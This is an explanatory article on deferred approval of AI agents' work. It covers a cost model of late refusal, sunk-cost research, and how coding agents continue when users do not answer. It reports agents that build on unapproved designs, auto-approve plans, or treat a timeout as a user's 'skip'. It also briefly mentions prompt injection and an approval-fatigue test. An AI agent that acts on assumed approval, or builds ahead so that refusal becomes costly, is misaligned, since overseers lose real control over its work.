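# Deferred human approval of AI agents' work, and how it becomes a foregone conclusion

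## Approving work before it starts and approving it while it continues

In deferred approval, a person approves or refuses something after work that depends on the decision has begun. Hospitals, IT departments and software teams all use it in some form. AI agents have made it more common, because an agent can assume approval and do a lot of work while the person it asked is in a meeting. The more work the agent does, the more a refusal would waste, and past some point a reviewer has good reason to accept even an item with an obvious fault.

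### Agents, pull requests and approval requests

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, distinguishes agents from chatbots, which only answer, by their ability to inspect files, run commands, use other software and change documents on a person's behalf. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point in the week, and someone running three agents is not watching any of them closely.

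Much of this work reaches people as pull requests. A software team keeps one main version of its code, and a developer who wants to change it works on a separate copy, or branch. *About pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes a pull request as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. Colleagues read the changed lines and comment, and the developer revises. The main version stays the same until somebody merges the result.

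In an approval request, an agent asks a person to allow or reject something specific, such as a command, a payment, a plan or a whole pull request. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, separates these requests from questions that an agent asks because it lacks information. An agent that asks permission can easily carry on as if it had been granted, because the answer is usually yes. If the agent asks which of five suppliers to use, it can only guess at the reply.

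### Blocking, deferred and retrospective approval

Suppose an agent is building an online shop. It first opens a pull request asking a developer to approve its database design, which sets out the tables for customers, products and orders and how they refer to one another. Its next task is to write the code that uses those tables. The design mistakenly allows each customer only one delivery address.

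Under *blocking approval*, the agent does nothing that depends on the design until the developer answers. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents works this way for sensitive actions. It records an interruption instead of carrying out the action, saves the state of the run, and resumes from the same point once a decision arrives, however late (OpenAI, *Guardrails and human review*).

Product documents also use "asynchronous" and "non-blocking" for approvals that are blocking in this sense. In Preloop's *Async Approvals*, the agent receives an immediate "pending" reply and may do other things, but the command runs only after a person approves it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes the same arrangement in a business system with 85 tools. The decision stays open as long as the agent's other work does not assume the answer. An agent that spent the wait writing code for the unapproved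 tables would have made this deferred approval.

Under *deferred approval*, the agent proposes the design and then writes the checkout, the order history and the delivery pages without waiting for an answer. Those pages are *dependent work*, which somebody would have to change or throw away if the developer refused the design. GitHub's stacked pull requests, announced in *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026), closely fit this case. They allow a developer or an agent to open a new pull request on top of one that is still waiting for review. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* puts the database design in the lower layers and the code that relies on it above, and recommends the method for agents that finish one task and start the next on top of it. Teams can still require approval for every layer, and must merge from the bottom up. That protects the main version of the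 code, but an agent can still build five layers on a design that nobody has read.

*Retrospective approval* is approval recorded after the action has happened. For example, an agent changes a live shop's database on Monday night, customers order through it, and the developer signs off on Tuesday. By then, rejecting the change can't prevent it and can only start a repair.

The *commit point* separates the Monday-night change from the unread stack. It is the moment after which an action takes effect outside the agent's workspace and nobody can discard it without consequences. Pan and Hou build a version of this line into their software by labelling every tool "read", "write" or "commit", with "commit" for effects that are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing to all of a company's stores. Before the commit point, a team can usually rely on *rollback*, which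 returns a system to an earlier recorded state so that later actions no longer count. Rollback makes undoing easy, but refusal still takes work because the checkout and the delivery pages need writing again. The *cost of refusal* is what it would take, from now on, to undo or redo the item and the work that depends on it.

### Why people defer

The most obvious reason to defer approval is that waiting wastes hours. When an agent has to ask before every file change and command, developers cannot "kick off a large task and walk away", as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it when introducing a way to avoid these prompts in the company's coding agent. GitHub's *Roll out stacked pull requests to your organization* makes a similar case for starting the next piece of work before reviews arrive, and adds that this matters most when the next piece depends on the last. So deferral is most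 attractive when rejecting one piece of work could also mean revising whatever was built on it.

Most requests are also fine, or at least most people treat them that way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic published both figures in support of its own product, and a user's decision doesn't prove that the work was sound or flawed. But the gap is wide, and a database design is more like a plan than a single command.

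An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. While a question is open, each agent may search for the answer itself or continue with the parts of its task that don't need it. Under the best policy, an agent never idles while it has such independent work left. Having more of this work can make it worth asking sooner, since the answer may arrive before the work runs out. The agents in this model never build on a guess. How much they can do while waiting depends on how much independent work there is. In the shop, the agent could write the help pages, but nearly everything else involves the tables.

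### A worked example

An invented example shows how delaying review weakens the case for refusing a flawed design. Keeping the design does 10 units of harm. Refusing it does 1 unit of harm at the start, plus 2 for each piece of work that depends on it. The agent adds 2 such pieces an hour, so refusing after *t* hours does 1 + 4*t* units of harm.

| Developer answers after | Dependent pieces | Cost of refusal | Harm if kept | Cheaper choice |
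|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 | 1 | 10 | Refuse |
| 1 hour | 2 | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 2 hours | 4 | 9 | 10 | Refuse |
| 3 hours | 6 | 13 | 10 | Keep |

After two and a quarter hours, approving the design becomes the better choice despite its flaw. An unbiased developer who looks at it after three hours and sees the flaw will compare the 13 units lost by refusing with the 10 units of harm from the flaw, and will approve it. Given the work already done, that is the right decision. A delay of this length changes the decision for flaws of moderate size, but a flaw that did 100 units of harm would still be well worth refusing at three hours. Even that flaw would become better to keep after a little more than a day of uninterrupted building.

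If each hour of waiting is also a loss of 1 unit, and *p* is the share of designs with such a flaw, blocking approval loses 3 units to waiting every time, plus 1 unit for each flawed design that the developer refuses, or 3 + *p* on average. Deferral loses nothing to waiting, but the developer keeps every flawed design, so the average loss is 10*p*. Deferral loses less when 10*p* is less than 3 + *p*, which is true when *p* is below one third. With one design in ten flawed, the average loss is 3.1 units for blocking and 1.0 for deferral. With half of them flawed, it is 3.5 for blocking and 5 for deferral.

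When fewer than a third of designs are flawed, deferral loses less time than waiting, even though the developer never refuses a flawed design. But the time lost would also be 10*p* with no review at all. The saving comes entirely from not waiting, and the developer's reading adds nothing to it. A slower reviewer strengthens the apparent case for deferral without making the review any more useful. If the answer takes six hours, deferral wins whenever fewer than two thirds of designs are flawed, and if it takes more than nine, deferral wins even if every design is flawed.

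The comparison also depends on how quickly the developer answers and how much independent work the agent has. If the developer answers within an hour, the penalty for refusing a design is only 5, so the review still works and flawed designs go back. The average penalty is then 5*p* for deferral and 1 + *p* for blocking, where *p* is the share of designs that are flawed, so deferral's is lower when *p* is below one quarter. If the wait is three hours but the agent has two hours of independent work to do meanwhile, the penalty for blocking falls to 1 + *p*, and deferral's is lower only when fewer than one design in nine is flawed. With three hours of such work, blocking has the lower penalty whenever *p* is above zero.

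The best argument for deferral is that redoing work may take little effort. An agent that writes two pieces an hour could rewrite one in half an hour, which is half a unit at the rate for waiting. The 2 units above also include people re-reading and re-testing the result. If people don't need to do this, refusal after three hours comes to 4 units, the developer refuses, and deferral averages 4*p*, which is below 3 + *p* unless every design is flawed. Much of the dispute over deferred approval is about whether half a unit or 2 units is closer to the truth for a given kind of work.

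*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how quickly an agent's work comes to depend on an early choice. The researchers removed information from agents' task instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. On a set of short tool-using tasks, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three tries in 78% of cases. The figure fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% at 70%, no better than the 40% for agents that never learned it. The decline was much gentler on code-repair tasks, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded in 71% of cases, against 46% for those that never did. The study tested missing information rather than refusals, so its results help show how much work an agent can still correct, but not whether a reviewer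 would ask it to.

All of this also assumes that whoever saves the time bears the harm. Suppose instead that the agent's team saves the three hours and the shop's customer-service staff deal with the misdirected parcels. The team then loses nothing by deferring approval, so deferral suits it however many designs are flawed, even when the two groups together lose. With one design in ten flawed, deferral lowers the total from 3.1 to 1.0 but leaves the staff 1 unit worse off unless somebody compensates them. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction. He lets agents run without prompts on all of his own coding, but when one reviews a pull request for him, which affects other teams, he goes back to checking each step himself.

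### Four pressures towards a late yes

The calculation includes only one of the pressures on a late reviewer, the effort that rework would actually take. This pressure is an example of *path dependence*, in which earlier steps make some later choices harder or impossible, even if everyone reasons well. ELR's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a law reporter's summary of a US federal appeals court ruling, describes the same problem in projects that an agency authorises without properly examining their environmental effects. The court held that such a decision itself puts the environment at risk, because it makes the project harder to stop later, and that judges should weigh this risk when they decide whether to halt work while a case is pending.

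*Sunk cost* is effort or money that people have already spent and can't recover, so it should not affect the decision. The three hours the agent spent on the shop are gone whether the developer says yes or no. After two hours, refusal costs 9 and the flaw costs 10, so refusing is the better choice. A developer who says yes at that point because so much is already there has given in to sunk cost, a tendency that psychologists have measured in experiments. An observer can distinguish this yes from the reasonable one an hour later only by estimating the costs still to come.

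Every system that asks for approval has a *default on silence*, which is what it does when the reviewer does not answer. It can wait, stop, or treat the silence as approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes requests that can wait for months, and suggests that the software pass a request to a manager or reject it if it times out. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out. Some coding agents instead continue when a timer runs out. A *silent approval*, by contrast, is one that a reviewer records without any written comment, so the record does not show how much they read.

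Reviewers who face too many requests, or have too little time for each, stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both rates may be lower than they would be in a real job, because the testers were working in a test environment and had little of their own to lose, but this is less likely to explain the drop. The work paused at each prompt until the tester answered, so making work wait does not by itself ensure careful reading. Deferring approval might help if it replaces fifty interruptions with one sitting at a time the reviewer chooses, but by then there is more to read, and more later work depends on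 it.

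## Experiments on why people keep going with work already paid for

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether sunk costs make people more willing to continue, usually by asking them whether to put more money into projects that are going badly. They call this tendency the *sunk-cost effect*, and continued investment in a failing project *escalation of commitment*. Most participants were students answering questions about imaginary companies, and in the classic experiments none was reviewing someone else's finished work. The results can still help show how much of late approval is due to sunk costs and how much to the rework that rejection would require.

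### The nearly finished aeroplane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane ordinary radar could not detect. When the $10 million project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and far more economical. Most students said they would spend the remaining money to finish their plane. Other students read about the same rival, but in their version the company had not started work, and most said they would not begin.

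| Version of the question | Still to spend | Would spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Your company, 90% complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Your company, not started | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Your company, not started, dearer plane | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company, 90% complete | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company, not started | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The gap between the first two rows could have an economic reason, although Arkes and Blumer saw no obvious one. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it has to pay for a whole plane. Arkes and Blumer realised that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they added the third version. That made the planes alike, but students then had to spend ten times as much to get one. No two versions offer the same plane at the same remaining cost and differ only in past spending.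 A student who ignored sunk cost could therefore reasonably finish the first plane and refuse to start either of the others.

Finishing the plane still looks unwise when a rival already sells a better one, yet 85% of people chose to finish it. Some of them may have been too optimistic. Arkes and Blumer put the first two questions to new groups of students. On average, those told that the plane was nearly finished gave it a 41% chance of financial success, and those told that work had not started gave it 34%. The researchers could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or deciding to continue made them optimistic.

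In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993), Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied how much a company had spent on a project separately from how close the project was to completion. People were more willing to continue when the project was closer to completion, but the amount spent made no reliable difference.

Research on software projects finds a larger role for money. Business students considering a runaway software project were more willing to continue it when the company had spent more and when the project was closer to completion, and they tended to give the money as their reason. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai asked auditors about real projects. Nearness to completion distinguished escalated projects from the rest better than the other explanations they tested.

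An agent can nearly finish its work before anyone reads it, so in deferred approval, closeness to completion probably influences the decision more than money already spent. That influence may also be stronger than it was in the experiments, where students had to pay to continue and could stop at no cost. By contrast, a developer who first looks at an online shop's database design after the agent has written the checkout can approve it with no further work that day, but rejecting it means rewriting pages.

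### Tickets and television dinners

A cleaner test uses something people have already paid for in full, with nothing left to finish. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, a meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) distinguish decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about putting more money into a project. They think earlier results conflicted partly because researchers had not separated the two. Approving finished work is more like the first kind of decision, such as whether to use a ticket, than the second, such as whether to pay for the rest of a plane.

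Arkes and Blumer charged the first 60 people to buy a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater $15, $13 or $8, in a random order set beforehand. They left out six who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

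This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences in the first half of the season were only just statistically significant, on a test for an effect in one direction, and the analysis of the whole season found no reliable effect of price. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one, although people who got it had paid much less and so had less to regret wasting. Still, these people were making real decisions about how to spend their evenings, and any effect of the price seems to have worn off within months.

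In another question, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, and discovered that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. But when they asked other students to choose between the same trips as a free prize, 44 of 86 still picked the $100 one. Nobody in that group had paid anything, so students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

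The television dinner experiment leaves less room for doubt. Students imagined that they had bought one dinner for $3 and an identical one for $5, cooked both for a friend who then cancelled, and had to throw one away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 one. The money was already spent, so about a quarter of the students seem to have chosen because of the past price. This choice would lose them nothing, since the dinners were equally good. A reviewer who accepts a harmful design because of the work behind it does lose something, and the experiment can't show how many people would do that.

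### Being responsible for the first decision

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic source for the idea that people persist to justify themselves. Staw gave 240 business students the financial history of a company and had half of them choose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. The other half were told that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the division funded first roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

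Later attempts to repeat Staw's finding that responsibility makes people persist have had little success, so it is weak grounds for assuming that a reviewer who did not choose the design is fairly safe. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered (the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data), found partial support.

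Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that people who chose a division often still prefer it when the bad results arrive, and that this preference, rather than responsibility for the choice, accounts for much of what looks like self-justification. On that view, a new decision-maker helps only if they would have chosen differently. A developer who always designs databases with one address per customer would not catch the shop's mistake, even if they had little to do with it.

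### When it makes sense to continue

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon defend some of this behaviour in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010). They argue that people can reasonably respond to past spending because it carries information about the chance of success, because it leaves less money and time for alternatives, and because a reputation for finishing things is worth having.

The argument from information is sound in some cases. Arkes and Blumer accept a version of it for someone waiting for a bus, since a long wait makes it more likely that the bus will come soon. In the shop, a working order-history page is evidence that the tables can store orders, but not that they can store two addresses, unless the agent tried to enter two. So a reviewer can learn something about a design from dependent work when the flaw in question would have shown up during that work, but learns nothing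 further from the number of hours the agent worked.

Limits on money and time are real too, but they are already among the downsides of refusing approval. If the shop has to open on Friday, rewriting the checkout on Thursday may mean missing the date.

The reputation argument is harder to apply to approvals, because reputation can be a reason to refuse. A reviewer who accepts whatever already exists gives others a reason to build first and ask later. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The reasoning behind this plan can be rational, although Arkes and Blumer call it irrational. Finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one, so even an official who ignored sunk cost might let the work continue.

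The objection therefore explains a good part of the aeroplane result, but not the television dinner result, where past prices carried no information and eating the cheaper dinner wouldn't have hurt anyone's reputation. People seem to give some weight to money they can't get back, but probably less than the gap between 85% and 17% suggests.

### Reviewers who did not start the work

The last two rows of the aeroplane table come closest to a reviewer's position. When the plane belonged to another company, 64% of students would have finished it, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company themselves. Outsiders were also less willing to start a plane from nothing. For both insiders and outsiders, the odds of a yes (the number of yeses for each no) were about 30 times higher when the plane was nearly finished than when it had not been started. The outsiders' figure is rough because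 the last row has only two yeses, and the wording of that question went back to addressing the student as the company. Still, distance seems to have made students more sceptical of the plane in general without making them much less sensitive to how far along it was.

*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint, studies the same problem using a controlled task instead of a questionnaire. It describes earlier behavioural evidence for the sunk-cost effect as limited and inconsistent, and reports two preregistered experiments in which participants responded to other people's past investments as well as their own. If this holds up, a reviewer can give weight to what somebody else has already invested in the work.

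Another difference is that agents' work is cheap. Arkes and Blumer thought people continue mainly to avoid seeming wasteful. Discarding an agent's work wastes little money and no person's time, so on their account a reviewer should find it easier than discarding a colleague's. But a reviewer sees five finished pages and may never learn what they cost. The theatre audience didn't respond more to a large discount than to a small one, which suggests that people don't closely track the sum. None of these experiments tested whether people react to the price of an agent's work or to the amount of it.

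Even a modest bias would matter in close cases. In the earlier example of the shop, a developer who counted each hour already worked as one extra unit lost by refusing would start accepting the flawed design after 1.8 hours, although refusing is the better choice until 2.25 hours. Still, rework contributes far more than sunk cost to the late approval there.

### What makes people more willing to stop

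Knowing about sunk cost does not seem to stop people from being influenced by it. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to 61 economics students whose lectures and textbook had covered the concept that term. A third chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had taken economics (32%) and those who had not (36%). This is only weak evidence that training doesn't help, because answers to the ski question may partly reflect what people infer from prices.

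Giving the decision to somebody new has better support, though the benefit varies. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*) and found conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. Making failure less risky for the people involved, another common recommendation, did not help. In the aeroplane questions, the share who would finish the plane was 21 percentage points lower for outsiders than for insiders, but nearly two thirds of outsiders would still finish it.

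William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested ways of getting managers to withdraw a failing new product in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997). Bringing in a new decision-maker helped, and so did a stopping rule that managers committed to before they knew how the product would sell. An agent could likewise have a rule to stop after an hour without an answer. At that point, refusing the shop's flawed design is still the better choice.

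A rule about the decision itself, such as refusing any design that sends parcels to the wrong address, is more demanding. After three hours, it would force the developer to refuse the design even though keeping it would do less harm. That loss may be worth accepting if knowing the rule will apply stops people from building ahead of approval. If it doesn't, the rule only adds rework.

Having an alternative can also make people less likely to continue a project because of what they have already spent. The business students with the runaway software project were less willing to continue it when they had another course of action available. But a recent purchase can make even a good alternative look wasteful. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether a printing company should pay $10,000 for a bankrupt competitor's press that was 50% faster than its own and cost half as much to run. When the company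 had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% said yes, compared with only 53% when it had just spent that money on its own press. Some of that gap may be sensible, since a printer who has just doubled capacity may not need more. But a team that has just received a feature from an agent may also hesitate to have it rebuilt because replacing it so soon looks wasteful, even if the agent could rebuild it well for a few dollars.

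### Language models in the decider's role

A team could also give the late decision to a language model, which has no savings or career at stake. In tests where a model only reads about past spending, that spending usually doesn't affect its decision. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. After bad results, the model gave the division $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen it. Staw's students had given about $13 million when they had made the choice themselves.

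The model was less impressive as an adviser. It rejected all 500 plans to reinvest in a failing division, but after the same bad results it also rejected 87% of plans to move the money elsewhere. Because it opposed nearly everything, its refusals to reinvest are weak evidence of good judgement.

Newer tests also find little effect of stated spending. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120B 12 variations of a sunk-cost question and collected 160 answers to each. Mentioning past investment never changed the share of answers in favour of continuing by more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with around 35 points in people. The question was easy, though, because it stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, which a reviewer of real work would have to find out.

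*CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Malberg and colleagues that language models recommend continuing failing projects when they read about sunk costs. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave five escalation scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection to seven models, most of them newer. All seven became slightly less willing to continue after reading about sunk costs. The result is not statistically reliable with only five scenarios, and letting the models reason for longer did not reliably change it.

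Barkett and colleagues did produce escalation when they changed the setting. Two copies of o4-mini that had to agree as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. The paper's average allocations for the two arrangements are inconsistent with its overall average, so the exact rates are doubtful. In another test, the model played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the character's stock options also depended on the division, so the investment served his interests regardless of what he had already spent.

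Past work has a clearer effect when it is part of what an agent reads as it carries out a task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before an agent started, they filled its record with either ten search steps down a dead end or ten irrelevant steps of about the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to move to a productive line of search after the dead-end steps than after the irrelevant ones. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven, including 15 points for Anthropic's Opus 5.

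The agents had no money invested and nothing close to completion, so this may have less to do with sunk cost than with a tendency to continue what is already written. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu gave the agents notes on the same work, described either as their own or as a previous assistant's, and found no detectable difference in switching. A second model brought in to review the shop's design may therefore add little if it starts by reading everything the first agent did, and a team might do better to show it only the design.

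The invented records may exaggerate the problem. Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory test in which agents did the early searching themselves while the search tool steered them towards the dead end. Many runs ended before the steering stopped, but the agents that continued after it stopped generally changed direction.

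## Coding agents that carry on when nobody answers

When a coding agent asks a question and the user is away, software with a rule for continuing without them can add its own answer to the agent's record of the task, which also includes what people have told the agent. The makers of four coding agents have handled unanswered questions in different ways, and three of them changed their approach during 2026.

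### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop and ask the user a multiple-choice question. In the online shop, it might ask whether a customer can have one delivery address or several. The agent used to wait for an answer, but from version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, it continued by itself if nobody answered within 60 seconds. Anthropic had not told users about the change, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* ("away from keyboard"). To turn the timer off, users needed an undocumented setting, which they shared in a GitHub discussion that drew 143 comments and 384 thumbs-ups.

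Anthropic reversed the default within days. According to the release notes for version 2.1.200, Claude Code no longer continues past unanswered questions by default, but users can choose a timeout. On 4 July, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) listed the reversal as a breaking change, one that can disrupt existing setups.

Thariq, the Claude Code engineer who had added the timer, apologised on the forum Hacker News. He had received a lot of feedback that questions were unexpectedly holding up long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. He agreed that it should have been optional from the start and mentioned in the list of changes. He also wrote that he had not really intended the question tool "to be a safety gate", although some users had come to treat it as one.

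Some of the replies supported his aim. One user had left the agent with what they hoped would be hours of work, and came back to find it had asked a question early on and done nothing since. Another user valued the questions as a last protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Much of the criticism was about Anthropic releasing a change like this without announcing it.

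Thariq's remark makes sense for a tool that collects preferences. If the agent guesses that a button should be blue, somebody can make it green in seconds. But the answer to the question about delivery addresses determines how the agent builds the tables, and nearly everything it writes afterwards depends on them. Three hours later, a wrong guess there may be too much work to reverse, even though it isn't dangerous in the way that deleting files is.

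The timer did not cover permission prompts or plan approvals, despite nocode.tech's headline about auto-approved actions. The release notes for the reversal mention only question dialogs, and Anthropic's current documentation limits the timeout to multiple-choice questions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes changes, but according to Anthropic's guide it can't edit files until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. So in July, an agent that had guessed an answer still needed permission for any action that had required it before. This protection was limited, because Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

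A timer as short as 60 seconds also has little advantage over a longer one for long jobs. If the user is away for three hours, the agent gets 179 minutes to work with a 60-second timer and 170 with a ten-minute timer. But the shorter timer can run out while the user is at their desk thinking about the question.

Claude Code's current timer is optional and has more safeguards. Users can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. It doesn't count down while the terminal reports that its window is in focus, and it restarts whenever the user presses a key. When it runs out, the program submits any options the user has already selected and tells the agent that the user may be away. The agent then uses its own judgement and can ask again later. Classmethod points out that the program does not select the option marked "Recommended" for the user.

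In *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Tsukuboshi (2026) suggests leaving the timer off for tasks likely to involve important decisions. That is sensible, though users can't always tell beforehand which tasks those will be.

### What other agents do with silence

The default on silence now differs both between products and between kinds of request.

| Agent | What is waiting | What happens if nobody answers |
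|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Multiple-choice question | It waits, unless the user has set a timer |
| Claude Code | Plan | In most sessions, the agent can't edit files |
| Jules | Plan | The agent goes ahead after a while |
| Cursor, from version 3.10 | Question | It waits |
| Codex, test versions of September 2026 | Question | It stays open while the agent works |

Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan before it writes any code, and the user can approve the plan or ask for changes. If the user leaves the page, Jules eventually approves the plan itself. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents this as a convenience, with "no need to babysit". The user's silence then counts as approval of the agent's whole approach, which is a bigger decision than the answer to most single questions.

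In January 2026, Google added a second agent, the Planning Critic, to review and improve plans that no person will approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced the rate of failed tasks by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. Google did not compare the critic with a user who reads the plan. A critic can notice a missing step, but it is no more likely than Jules to know that customers need several addresses if nobody has mentioned it.

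Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported users' silence to the model as a decision to skip the questions. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, Devin Baillie (2026) described unanswered questions that came back to the agent with the message "Questions skipped by the user" and an instruction to continue. In a test, Baillie left eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours, and all eight produced the message, after delays of between 18 minutes and more than three hours. An earlier set had taken only 44 seconds. At least once, the message reached the agent while Baillie was still filling in the answers, and the agent never received them.

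Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to dropped connections. When a connection closed after being idle for too long, the software treated the missing answer as an empty one and described it as a skip. But an employee gave a different account in another forum thread, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*. The employee agreed that the model couldn't distinguish a timeout from a skip, but defended continuing as the best default for most users. Users in that thread wanted an option to turn the timeout off, and wanted the software to notify the model when a timeout had occurred.

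The fix took some time to reach everyone. In June, staff said in the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that they had removed the automatic skip, but the user who had opened the thread then reproduced the skip in three ways. Staff later told Baillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for an answer, and the question stays open even if the connection drops. They did not add a separate message for timeouts, because the software should no longer record a skip unless the user chooses one.

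OpenAI's Codex also had a 60-second timer on questions it asked while planning. According to Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (2026), the timer was an optional part of the question that the model could include. The agent could therefore decide how long to wait for an answer. A request for a setting to turn the timer off was still open on 31 July.

By 5 September, OpenAI was testing questions that stay open while Codex works, but had not yet included them in a stable release. Vaughan explains in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* that users can see how many questions are pending, open them, draft answers, skip some and return to others later. The agent receives no reply to a skipped question, and takes any answer into account at its next opportunity. Vaughan also mentions a countdown on new questions, which disappears when the user opens one, but does not explain what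 happens if it reaches zero.

With an open question, the software doesn't have to invent an answer, but the agent may still build on a guess. Vaughan's example is whether a renamed piece of code must stay compatible with older code that uses it. If the agent keeps renaming before it hears back, the approval is deferred, but the open question gives the user a chance to correct the agent before it finishes. In the worked example of the shop, refusing the design after 30 minutes loses 3 units, compared with 13 after three hours.

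### How "no answer" becomes "yes"

A language model running as an agent works from a written record, which contains its instructions, its earlier steps and the results of each tool it has used. Asking the user is one of these tools, and in the ordinary arrangement the model can't continue until the tool returns something. In the shop, Cursor's old behaviour would have turned silence into consent like this:

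1. The agent asks whether customers can have one delivery address or several, and recommends one.
2. The user is away, so the question stays on the screen and the software waits.
3. The connection closes. The software has no answer to return, so it returns an empty one.
4. The software turns the empty answer into a sentence stating that the user skipped the question, and adds it to the record.
5. The model reads this as a decision to leave the choice to the agent. In a case that one Cursor user described, the agent noted that the user had skipped and that it was proceeding with defaults.
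6. The agent creates tables with room for one address, then writes the checkout and the delivery pages to match.
7. The user comes back to finished files. The question may still be on the screen, but answering it no longer has any effect.

If the software reported a timeout as a timeout, the record would at least be accurate. An agent that knows nobody has answered might stop, or choose the option that is easier to change later. Claude Code's message that the user may be away gives the agent this information. But if the agent writes the checkout anyway, rejecting the tables takes just as much work as it would with a wrong record.

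An accurate record can still help the reviewer find where the agent guessed. For automated runs, Vaughan suggests telling the agent to take the most conservative interpretation and leave a note in the code where it did so. A developer who sees the note next to the address table can check that choice before reading five pages that depend on it.

Software can also treat a missing approval as a no. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, and then continue with the task. This works reasonably well for a single command, because the agent can look for another way to do the same thing. It is less useful for a question with several possible answers, such as a choice between one address and several, because the agent still has to pick an answer or stop.

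### What Anthropic's approval figures show

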